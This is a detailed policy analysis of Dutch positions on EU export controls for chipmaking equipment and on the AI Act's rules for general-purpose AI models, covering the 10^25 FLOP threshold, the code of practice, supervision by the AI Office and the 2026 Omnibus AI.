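The legal case for Union control is stronger than the system the Union has built to exercise it. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission change the list in Annex I through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. The changes must conform to commitments that the member states, and in some cases the Union, have accepted in international export control groups or treaties, so the Commission cannot add a machine simply because it considers the machine dangerous.

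An update normally starts in one of those groups. For most chipmaking equipment, that group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. The Commission then drafts a new Annex I, consults national experts and adopts the text. Parliament and the Council have a period to object. If neither does, the Commission publishes the list and every member state must apply it.

The EU is not a member of Wassenaar, which is odd for an area of exclusive Union power. All its member states belong except Cyprus, which must apply the resulting controls but has no say in them. According to the Commission's white paper, the governments do not even agree a common position before the meetings. The Commission also conceded in the paper that the Union could not introduce uniform controls of its own, apart from a limited and untested power over surveillance technology.

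The consensus rule also gave Russia influence over the EU's list. The law firm Pillsbury writes in *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) that Russian vetoes on new dual-use entries have effectively stalled Wassenaar since 2022. Some changes still got through, and the EU adopted those in the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). But Russia could keep new controls on chip equipment off the Wassenaar list, and those controls stayed off Annex I too while the Commission waited for Wassenaar.

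In the white paper, the Commission suggested two ways around the veto. It could propose a law adding the blocked items to Annex I, but Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. Or the member states could confirm that they had accepted the new controls as international commitments even though Russia had prevented a Wassenaar decision, and the Commission could then use its existing power under Article 17. The Commission also asked whether the Union needed a new legal provision for adopting common controls quickly. Of the three options, such a provision would have shifted the most power away from national governments.

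The governments answered together in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). They considered an ordinary law unsuitable for adding items temporarily and asked the Commission to study Article 17 instead. In response to the Commission's proposal for a new forum of senior officials, the governments pointed to the Council working party that already dealt with dual-use goods. The Commission also wanted to bring forward its evaluation of the regulation from 2026–2028 to early 2025, which might have led to a reform proposal, but the governments thought applying the current rules should come first.

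In its May 2024 conclusions, the Council also underlined that national controls "remain a Member State competence". After Werner, this can be right only in the limited sense that member states have the power because EU law grants it. The Council cannot overrule the Court by adopting conclusions. But the statement matters politically, because the governments that approved it would have to vote for any law that narrowed Article 9, and they were clearly unwilling to do so at the time.

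The Commission therefore ended up with a modest way to coordinate national lists. Under a recommendation it announced in April 2025, member states can share draft lists with the Commission and each other and invite comments before adopting them (European Commission, 2025). Agence Europe notes in *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists* that every step is voluntary. The Netherlands can still adopt a list without showing anyone a draft.

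### What Annex I took over in 2025 and 2026

The attempt to get around Russia was more successful. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that all of them had accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the memorandum to the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The Commission sent the documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts a week later and adopted the new list on 8 September. The list took effect on 15 November, after the period for objections had passed. It places items that Wassenaar had not approved in a new "500 series".

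The Dutch government already controlled the most precise immersion DUV machines and all but two of the other new EU items. The ministry knew of no company in the Netherlands that made or exported either of those two. The conversion table in the Staatscourant shows that Annex I took over from the second Dutch list dry-etching equipment, which uses gases instead of liquids to remove material from the wafer. It also took over EUV masks, certain scanning electron microscopes, advanced integrated circuits and computers that contain them.

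For ASML, the change therefore mostly meant new code numbers. It had a greater effect in the other 26 member states. If a German chip factory wants to sell a used immersion machine with an overlay error of 1.3 nanometres to a buyer in China, it now needs a licence from the German authorities, even if they have never sent it a notice. The gap that the Commission had criticised remained for a machine with an error of 1.8 nanometres, which only the Dutch list covered after that update.

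The update was only partly a sign that the EU was consolidating its powers over export controls, although many experts saw it that way, according to the research service's briefing. The Commission had described the member states' commitments as a condition for using Article 17, and it acted after every government had given them. If the Dutch government had refused, the Commission would have had a much weaker legal basis, and perhaps none. Each government seems to have something close to a veto over additions made by this route, which it would not have over an ordinary law.

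The route could also be vulnerable in court. Article 17 refers to commitments that states have accepted as members of the international groups, so an exporter who lost a sale might argue that a promise Wassenaar never adopted does not count. But the Commission says in its memorandum that the power extends to commitments the group has not yet added to its list.

The member states soon began work on the next update. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) shows that the Council's working party had it on the agenda for meetings in January and April 2026. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), by the trade software company AEB, lists the main additions in chipmaking as equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography, for EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers.

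Some of these additions resemble entries that stayed on the Dutch list in 2025, including tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium in layers one atom thick. Where the two lists now cover the same equipment, Article 9 no longer supports the Dutch entry, and the government will have to withdraw it as it did the year before. AEB does not name the less precise immersion DUV machines among the additions.

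These updates moved equipment from national to EU control without changing the rules on who may control what. A delegated act can amend the annexes but not Article 9, so the Dutch government can still list equipment that the EU has left out. Removing that power would require the kind of law that the governments showed no interest in passing in 2024.

### What The Hague wants in common and what it wants to keep

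Dutch governments have wanted common listing from the start. In a March 2023 letter, the cabinet wrote that besides seeking international controls it would take steps "nationally and in the EU context" (translation from WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls*, 2023). Two years later, the Netherlands and the other member states made the commitments that put the most important Dutch national controls on Annex I. The explanatory note to the Dutch order of November 2025 contains no objection to the transfer.

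When the EU lists a machine, owners in other member states also need a licence to export it, and China has less reason to single out the Netherlands for retaliation. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the 2025 update "vital for the economic security of European companies", according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*.

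The title of that article is overstated, because the EU did not take over licensing. The European Commission states in a factsheet on the white paper that member states decide whether to authorise or block an export from their territory. The Dutch cabinet and the Commission therefore agree more than their language suggests. Both want common lists, and the Commission did not propose in its white paper to issue licences itself. They disagree over whether a government should be free to control further items without first consulting the others.

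Other governments have also wanted both common rules and the freedom to set their own. The Commission supported a more common approach by citing Laurence Boone, then France's state secretary for European affairs, who had said in March 2023 that the EU needed to complete its doctrine on which technologies it was willing to export and where. Yet France later adopted national controls on emerging technologies, as did Germany, Italy and Finland, according to Pillsbury. The July 2026 compilation that Lester describes still contained three national lists, so the common list had not made national lists unnecessary.

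Moving a machine to the EU list, Annex I, can bring it under EU001, a general licence that lets exporters send most listed items to certain countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. Pillsbury notes that EU001 covers the items added in 2025. ASML should therefore be able to ship its most precise immersion DUV machines to an American or Japanese chipmaker without asking Dutch officials to approve each sale. EU001 does not cover Taiwan or South Korea, so sales to the largest makers of AI chips and memory still need another licence. To keep a promise to cap exports of these machines to every country outside the Union, the Dutch government would first have to persuade the EU to change EU001.

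## What the Netherlands wanted for general-purpose AI in the AI Act

Dutch export controls affect AI only through the machines used to make AI chips. The models trained on those chips come under the AI Act, over which the Netherlands had no veto. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the most capable models out of the Act, but the Dutch cabinet told parliament that it wanted the Act to include them.

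### From the Council text to ChatGPT

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems mainly by use. Software that ranks job applicants would be high-risk and have to meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight, while a spam filter would not. A model that can do both tasks, and thousands of others, did not fit this scheme well. The proposal contained no requirements for general-purpose AI, as the economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, explained to parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023).

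The Council added some. Ministers unanimously approved its text as the mandate for negotiating with the European Parliament on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Dutch government was pleased with the text for other reasons. Two weeks before the vote, Adriaansens (2022), in *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, told parliament that it contained the great majority of the Dutch points. At Dutch request, the text required public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI, allowed people to complain to a supervisor, and required developers to consider fundamental rights in their risk analysis. These were natural priorities for the Netherlands, where the tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

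General-purpose AI does not appear in that account of the Act. *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (Adriaansens and van Huffelen, 2022) does not list it among the priorities that the Netherlands raised at the meeting itself, either. (Alexandra van Huffelen was the state secretary for digital affairs.) The cabinet had sought a national system of supervision, as the Tweede Kamer had asked, but within a year it wanted European supervision for the largest models.

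Members of parliament were also slow to focus on the subject. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records a debate on 30 May 2023 in which the GroenLinks member wanted environmental standards for large models such as GPT. The member for the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, complained that Google was not offering its chatbot Bard in the EU. The VVD, a liberal party in the coalition, mostly wanted the Act to come quickly.

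By the autumn of 2023 the cabinet had a position on general-purpose AI. Its written answers of 2 October, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), list the regulation of large multi-purpose AI systems as a continuing concern and give transparency requirements as an example. Four days later, Adriaansens put general-purpose AI first on the list of Dutch priorities for the trilogue.

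### The Council's design and Parliament's

The Council and the European Parliament had chosen different things to regulate. Adriaansens illustrated the difference with GPT-4, a foundation model, and ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI system that uses GPT-4 to write text on request. The Council's proposed duties applied to systems like ChatGPT, and only if customers could use them for high-risk purposes. The Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models.

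The cabinet described both designs in its answers of 20 October, also published as a Tweede Kamer *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023). They differed on several points:

| | Council text, December 2022 | Parliament text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | General-purpose systems that customers can and may use for high-risk purposes | Foundation models, whatever their use |
| Duties | Adapted high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and human oversight | Direct duties, including risk mitigation and data governance |
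| Where the details stand | In later implementing acts | In the Act itself |
| Can a developer exclude high-risk use? | Yes, if it does so in good faith | No |
| When a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system | When it puts the system to a high-risk use | Only when it substantially modifies the system |

The high-risk requirements did not fit general-purpose systems exactly, so the Council wanted the Commission to adapt them later through detailed rules called implementing acts. The Commission would have had time to do this carefully, but developers would have had to wait to learn their duties.

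The Dutch cabinet said the final Act had to close the gap shown in the bottom row of the table. Suppose a recruitment agency asks an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the Council's text, the agency has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the requirements. The chatbot's developer must help by providing information, unless it has forbidden such uses. Under Parliament's text, as the cabinet read it, the agency would not become a provider because it had not changed the chatbot technically. The model behind the chatbot would have to meet Parliament's duties, but nobody would be responsible for how the agency used the chatbot.

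The Council's text was also weak on risks that arise outside high-risk systems. Adriaansens pointed out on 6 October that some complex systems create risks in any context, for instance because they can help spread disinformation or write malicious code. A chatbot used to write malware is not a high-risk system in the Act's sense, and its user is unlikely to apply for approval. The cabinet therefore supported putting one or more requirements for such systems directly into the Act. It also wanted developers to share essential information with every company that builds on a general-purpose system, whereas the Council's text gave this right only to companies building high-risk systems.

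### The cabinet's reply to the PVV

The PVV thought it was much too early to restrict general-purpose AI. Its members asked whether the cabinet knew of a paper on the subject that Germany had circulated in early September, and urged it to side with Germany. They argued that every restriction would slow innovation and leave Dutch companies behind the rest of the world.

The cabinet would not discuss the German paper, but it set out its own view, part of which was close to the PVV's. It preferred the Council's definition of general-purpose AI, which was based on what people could use a system for. Parliament defined foundation models by technical features, including large amounts of computing power and broad training data, and the cabinet feared that technical progress would make such a definition outdated. It also thought companies could carry out some duties, such as mitigating risks, more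 effectively in the finished system than in the underlying model.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had told the government something similar. According to Adriaansens, they said several times at a meeting on 23 August that the risk lay mainly in the application of AI and less in the models. Someone compared a model to a hammer, which people can use for many different jobs.

The cabinet accepted the comparison only in part. Companies increasingly build their products on a few large models, so the cabinet wanted more transparency from the developers of those models. It argued that this would make innovation easier for those companies without slowing the developers. It also wanted requirements for the more complex systems "or possibly the underlying models", because of what it called justified public concern. It suggested either monitoring combined with "mandatory self-regulation via codes of conduct",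 or external audits or checks by supervisors.

On 20 October, the Dutch cabinet was still open to an instrument that France, Germany and Italy proposed a month later as the main rule.

### The French, German and Italian paper

For a short time the Council seemed close to agreement. On 17 October the Spanish government, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, announced progress on the core of the Act, including a graduated approach to foundation models, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2023), a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco. This approach meant lighter duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. But by 21 November, member states were arguing about whether to impose any requirements on foundation models at all, Adriaansens and van Huffelen told parliament in *Brief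 van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2023).

Two days before that letter, Luca Bertuzzi reported for the news site Euractiv that France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would have to follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and testing. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could introduce them later if companies kept breaking the codes.

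The three governments argued that the Act should regulate uses rather than technology. This is a serious argument, because a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients knows far more about the danger to those patients than the company that trained the model, and can check the results. The whole Act rested on this idea. After the final deal, the German digital industry association Bitkom complained that the EU had abandoned it by regulating general-purpose models as a technology, whatever their use.

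But the argument works only where someone is responsible for the use and willing to follow the rules, and a person using a model to write malware is not willing to follow them. Only the developer can test a model for the ability to help write malware before releasing it, and try to limit that ability. Many companies may also build on the same model, and it makes little sense for each to search separately for a flaw that the developer could find once.

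Another argument, about innovation, was that legislators were drafting rules in a few weeks for a technology that most of them had first used less than a year earlier. They might easily get the rules wrong, and a code of conduct is quicker to rewrite than an EU regulation. The Dutch cabinet took this point seriously and repeatedly asked for rules that could change with the technology. But a code without penalties gives a company that is competing hard little reason to run expensive tests that its competitors skip.

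France and Germany also had developers to protect. Mistral AI in Paris, in which ASML later bought its stake, was only months old, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg was small beside OpenAI or Google. The Dutch cabinet had conceded on 2 October that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but it had also noted that requirements for large language models would apply equally to foreign companies that wanted to sell in Europe. If the heavy duties applied only to the largest models, they would initially affect American developers much more than European ones.

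The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so one more government would have given them a blocking minority in the Council. This made the views of a medium-sized country like the Netherlands more important than usual.

### The Dutch answer of 1 December 2023

D66, another coalition party, asked the cabinet to hold firm and to confirm that self-regulation through codes of conduct was not enough. The cabinet's reply of 1 December, in another *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023) of the Tweede Kamer, is the fullest public statement of the Dutch position from the negotiations.

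The cabinet said that foundation models can carry inherent risks, and that the Act should address these by placing proportionate duties on the models' developers. It therefore still favoured regulating both foundation models and general-purpose systems. It wanted clear, lasting definitions, and transparency requirements for all foundation models so that other developers would know enough to build on them safely.

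The cabinet would "preferably" also require developers to analyse and mitigate risks, at least for larger and more complex models that could cause systemic risks. It wanted "systemic risks" to include risks to public safety and human rights. It asked for strong and clearly organised European supervision. It thought that requirements in codes of practice were not enough on their own, though codes could work out the details of legal requirements if there was a strong enforcement mechanism.

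The cabinet firmly demanded transparency, but it asked only "preferably" for a duty to reduce risks and might have traded that duty away. In these answers it asked for duties on developers but not for a cap on training.

Ministers told parliament on 21 November that the Dutch aims were unchanged. The general direction was indeed the same, since the cabinet had supported requirements for risky general-purpose systems from early October. But by December its position was firmer on two points. In October it had thought that companies could mitigate some risks better in the finished system, whereas in December it preferred to require the developers of the largest models to mitigate risks. It also rejected codes as a substitute for law, after suggesting mandatory self-regulation as an option in October.

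By then the cabinet was a caretaker government. The PVV had become the largest party in the Tweede Kamer on 22 November, nine days before the answer. A foreign government relying on the Dutch position would have had good reason to ask how long that position would last.

### How the final rules compare

The last trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks. According to Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*, developers of general-purpose AI would have to provide technical documentation, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Those with the most powerful models would also have to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2023) judged that the deal largely followed the Spanish presidency's last proposals and in some respects did not go as far as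 Parliament had wanted. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) congratulated the negotiators but criticised the rules for foundation models and open-source AI.

The adopted text, which the Council of the EU published in 2024 and the Union amended in 2026, regulates "general-purpose AI models". The name comes from the Council's design, and the idea of regulating models directly comes from Parliament's. A model qualifies if it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so the definition depends on what the model can do, much as the Dutch cabinet had wanted.

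The cabinet got most of what it asked for on transparency. Under Article 53, developers must give the companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. This duty covers all such companies, as Adriaansens had proposed in October, not only those building high-risk systems. Developers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties unless they pose systemic risk, so the Act does not quite provide the transparency "for all" that the Dutch had sought. Most of the largest developers are American, and Article 54 requires developers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it.

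The Act's rules on risk are stricter than the Dutch minimum. Article 55 makes what the cabinet had called preferable a legal duty for every model with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, which covers both Dutch examples.

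Article 25 also closes the gap in Parliament's text. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the system's provider, even if it has not changed the technology. The recruitment agency would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. The chatbot's developer can still avoid the duty to help by clearly ruling out such uses, as it could under the Council's text.

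### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

The threshold counts the total number of calculations over the whole training, not the speed at which the chips perform them. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

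training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model does about two calculations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula.

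Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because the company published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on a similar amount of text but took only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply to it. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

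The chips that trained Llama 3.1 each performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A regulator can therefore use the number of chips a company has to predict roughly whether it could cross the threshold.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The Act allows for this in several ways. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will, but may argue under Article 52 that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. It can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, without waiting for a new law.

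In October 2023, the Dutch cabinet objected to defining foundation models by technical features that would become outdated. The Act does use such a feature, but only to decide which models face additional duties, and the Commission can update it, which addresses much of the objection. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet said the additional duties were meant to regulate the most powerful models on the European market.

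### The code of practice

The final Act gives codes of practice the role the cabinet had described on 1 December. Articles 53 and 55 contain the duties, and Article 56 provides for a code that explains how to fulfil them. A developer can use the code to show that it complies. A developer that does not sign has the same duties but must show compliance in another way.

Independent experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories must examine four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic,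 Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

France, Germany and Italy had proposed making codes the main source of a developer's duties, initially without penalties. Under the Act, Meta still has to comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the code of practice, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

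### Supervision from Brussels

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission does this through the AI Office, a department it set up in early 2024. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the Union or order its withdrawal. The rules for these models were among the first to apply, 12 months after the Act entered into force, as the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer. The Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later under the Act's timetable.

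The Netherlands had asked for supervision of this kind. In October 2023 Adriaansens wrote that the country had recently joined several others in supporting European supervision of AI systems with, among other features, a systemic impact. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the cabinet argued in May 2024 that these models are large and complex and can affect the whole Union. It said that supervising them takes specialist knowledge and money, which member states do better to pool. The argument is sensible, because few national regulators could hire enough people to test a frontier model, and 27 separate investigations of the same model would mostly duplicate each other.

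The cabinet still wanted several Dutch regulators to supervise high-risk uses, because a health inspectorate understands hospitals better than the Commission does. But for general-purpose models themselves, the cabinet helped argue for a system in which Dutch authorities cannot enforce the rules. If a Dutch regulator suspects that a developer is ignoring Article 55, it can ask the Commission to act, but the Commission decides whether to do so. The Dutch government therefore cannot promise another country that the EU will enforce these duties against a particular company. Whether it could add stricter rules of its own is a separate legal question.

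### Dutch influence on the result

The final Act closely resembles the Dutch position of 1 December. Writing for the cabinet in January 2024, van Huffelen and Adriaansens (2024) said in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 5 december 2023* that the deal seemed broadly to match the Dutch aims, but that they could not assess it properly because the text was not yet available. The EU institutions were then working out the details without the member states.

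Governments kept their negotiating positions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who persuaded whom. The Dutch cabinet refused to describe other countries' positions to parliament, citing Article 68 of the constitution, which lets ministers withhold information in the interest of the state. It published its own general aims but not the compromises it would accept. At the ministers' meeting on 5 December, the day before the final trilogue, the Netherlands publicly did little more than support the Spanish presidency and ask for a quick conclusion.

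The Act might have looked much the same if the Dutch cabinet had said nothing. The European Parliament had wanted direct duties for foundation models since June, and the Act could not pass without its approval. Spain had been working on a graduated approach since October. Adriaansens had also warned the Dutch parliament that a single member state has limited direct influence in a trilogue, because the presidency negotiates for all of them and trades one subject against another.

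The evidence of Dutch influence is somewhat better for supervision, where the cabinet later said it had worked hard with other countries for the outcome. But this is the government's description of its own efforts, and it is less specific than the claims from 2022, when the cabinet named provisions that the Council had added at Dutch request.

In the weeks before the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, France and Germany were still arguing for looser requirements, including those for the most powerful models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. A source told the news agency that the text had changed little at the last minute. The two largest member states had failed to reopen the December deal, which suggests that by then it would have been just as hard for the Netherlands to make the rules stricter.

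## Dutch positions in EU AI debates since the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply, the Commission proposed two laws. The Omnibus AI would amend the AI Act, mainly by delaying the high-risk rules, while the Digital Omnibus would change EU law on privacy, data and cybersecurity. The Dutch government accepted somewhat looser rules for AI than the 2024 Act contained, but on most points it wanted stricter ones than the Commission had proposed. The debate was mostly about high-risk systems and only a little about the most capable models.

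### The first assessment

Just before the proposals appeared, the Dutch cabinet had asked for simpler digital laws in a non-paper, an informal document that governments use to promote ideas in Brussels. In *Omnibus AI en Omnibus Digitaal*, foreign minister Van Weel (2025) summarised the non-paper's principles for parliament on 12 December: simplification should not weaken the aims of the laws, companies should get practical help to comply, and supervisors across the Union should interpret the rules in the same way.

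The Dutch cabinet liked much of the AI Omnibus, including simpler quality management for small companies, but objected to how the Commission wanted to delay the high-risk rules. For sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, the rules would start six months after the Commission decided that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as machines, they would start 12 months after such a decision, and no later than 2 August 2028. The cabinet preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to be ready. For the listed uses, it also wanted a shorter delay of about nine months, until May 2027.

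Its other main objection was to the Commission's plan to drop a registration duty. A company can skip the high-risk requirements if it decides that its system poses no significant risk even though customers use it in a high-risk area, for instance because the software only converts job applications into a standard format. The company must still enter the system in a public database. Van Weel replied that dropping this duty would make supervision harder and save companies little.

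The Commission also wanted to let developers of all AI systems and models use sensitive personal data, such as data on race or health, to find and correct bias. The Act allowed this only for high-risk systems. The cabinet did not reject the idea but wanted to study whether the benefit justified the risk of leaks and misuse. The Commission had not assessed the impact of either omnibus, which made such questions hard to answer.

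### What the Council changed

The governments negotiated quickly, and on 13 March 2026 their ambassadors approved a common position. A new Dutch cabinet was in office by then, but it kept the old cabinet's aims. A week earlier, Willemijn Aerdts, its state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, had described the expected result in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026). She expected the registration duty to stay and the high-risk rules to start on fixed dates that did not depend on a Commission decision. Developers would be allowed to use sensitive data to counter bias only where strictly necessary, as the EU's data protection authorities had advised.

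Too few governments supported a shorter delay. The final law uses the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the Council in effect removed the chance of an earlier start. The Netherlands got the certainty it had asked for, but the delay for the listed uses is 16 months, seven more than it had wanted.

### What a minister may say under a reservation

The cabinet liked this position, but the Netherlands was not free to support it when the ambassadors met on 13 March. On 24 February the Eerste Kamer (the Senate) had decided that both omnibuses were politically important enough for it to demand special information about the negotiations. Article 4 of the Dutch act approving the Lisbon Treaty allows this, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Digitaal pakket van de Europese Commissie* (2026). The government then had to enter a parliamentary scrutiny reservation in the Council, a notice to the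 other governments that the Dutch parliament is still examining a proposal.

A minister can still speak while a reservation stands. Dutch negotiators continued to present the December assessment, including its concerns, but they had to add the reservation each time and could not endorse the compromise. In a memo of 5 March, officials at the Ministerie van Economische Zaken concluded that the Netherlands would have to abstain, which would have counted as a vote against a text that the Dutch government welcomed. Abstaining was the plan a week before the meeting, but Aerdts did not report in her May letters what the Dutch ambassador did there.

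Aerdts asked the senators on 6 March to lift the reservation on the AI omnibus, warning that it could weaken the Dutch position on both laws. They kept it until they had questioned her on 17 March, four days after the Council had gone ahead. At that hearing, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een mondeling overleg* (2026), she said it was sometimes hard to raise concerns in Brussels and then admit that the Netherlands could not vote, and that other governments might conclude the Dutch had not made up their minds.

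In return for lifting the reservation, the senators got promises about information. The cabinet would:

- report on progress before meetings of the telecoms ministers;
- give timely notice of options that affected Dutch aims;
- give timely notice if it expected to depart from its stated position;
- report substantial additions to the proposals or removals from them;
- send information about a coming deal early enough for the Senate to debate it;
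- compare the final result with the original Dutch aims.

The Senate (Eerste Kamer) lifted the reservation on 24 March without a vote. Members of the party Forum for Democracy had their opposition recorded, according to the Senate's *Hamerstuk*.

The reservation made ministers explain themselves, but it did not delay the Council or bind the cabinet to a particular vote afterwards. Such reservations also apply only to proposals for EU laws, so a minister can add a chipmaking machine to the Dutch national control list by ministerial order without facing one.

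### The failed trilogue and the machinery compromise

The trilogues on the Omnibus AI began in late March, and the one on 28 April ended without a deal. The main obstacle was a proposed change to how the AI Act treats products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The Act divides these product laws into two groups. For products in the first group, such as toys and machinery, the high-risk requirements apply directly to the AI inside them. For products in the second, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the product's own law. The European Parliament and some governments wanted to move laws from the first group to the second, which would spare manufacturers from following two sets of rules.

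The Dutch cabinet opposed this. Under the original Act, for example, the maker of a factory robot that uses AI to decide when to stop for a nearby worker would have to meet requirements on data quality and human oversight once the high-risk rules applied. If machinery moved to the second group, these requirements would not apply until machinery law was amended. Aerdts told the Tweede Kamer in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026) that moving laws between the groups would cause confusion and delay, and that some requirements might go unchecked. The Netherlands had also signed a Spanish-drafted non-paper against the change. Several other governments had spoken well of the non-paper in Council working parties.

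This support did not last. By 6 May the proposed compromise would move only the machinery law, and the Netherlands did not object. Aerdts explained that the change mattered a great deal to other governments and to Parliament, and that their pressure had shifted opinion quickly. Without a deal, companies would also have had to meet the original high-risk rules from 2 August, even though the EU was about to postpone them. The cabinet also wanted a new ban on sexual deepfakes. The negotiators reached a deal on 6 May.

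The Netherlands got safeguards meant to ensure that the EU writes the AI requirements into machinery law. These were important to the cabinet, but they are promises of further legislation, and until that legislation applies, a robot maker has fewer AI duties than the original Act would have imposed. However, the change affected only one law. Dutch and Spanish resistance may have helped to limit it, although Aerdts did not claim credit for this.

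The cabinet had also promised to inform the Senate before a deal. On 30 April the Senate's two rapporteurs asked in *Ontwikkelingen triloogonderhandelingen Omnibus AI* (Van de Sanden and Fiers, 2026) why the talks had failed and what position the cabinet was taking on the disputed points. They requested an answer by six o'clock on 4 May. Aerdts replied on 8 May, two days after the deal, in *Digitaal pakket van de Europese Commissie* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2026) that the cabinet had chosen to report the outcome of both rounds in a single letter. This seems inconsistent with the promise, since senators could no longer influence the deal. But the agreements with the Senate contain no penalty for a late answer, and a minister in fast negotiations has an obvious reason to wait.

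### The law as adopted

The European Parliament adopted the Omnibus AI in June 2026, according to the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Aerdts had told parliament in May that the parts of the Council's position that mattered to the cabinet had survived the trilogues. The main changes affect different kinds of AI:

| Change | What it affects | Dutch aim | Result |
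|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for listed high-risk uses | High-risk systems | Fixed date, about nine months' delay | Fixed date, 16 months' delay |
| End of registration for systems that companies consider low-risk | Systems in high-risk areas | Keep registration | Registration stays |
| Requirements for AI in machines move to machinery law | High-risk systems in machines | No move | Move, with safeguards |
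| Wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | All AI systems and models | Strict limits | Only where strictly necessary |
| AI Office supervises systems built on the same company's general-purpose model | General-purpose AI | Exceptions for national matters | Exceptions included |
| Ban on systems that can make child abuse images or nude images without consent | Any such system | A workable and enforceable ban | Ban added |

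Only the change to the AI Office's powers is specifically about general-purpose AI. The permission to use sensitive data also covers general-purpose models, but developers can choose whether to use it. In its letters, the cabinet mentions no change to the threshold of 10^25 operations, or to the duties to test the most capable models and reduce systemic risk. The Omnibus AI is therefore weak evidence of how the Netherlands would respond to a proposal to loosen or tighten those duties.

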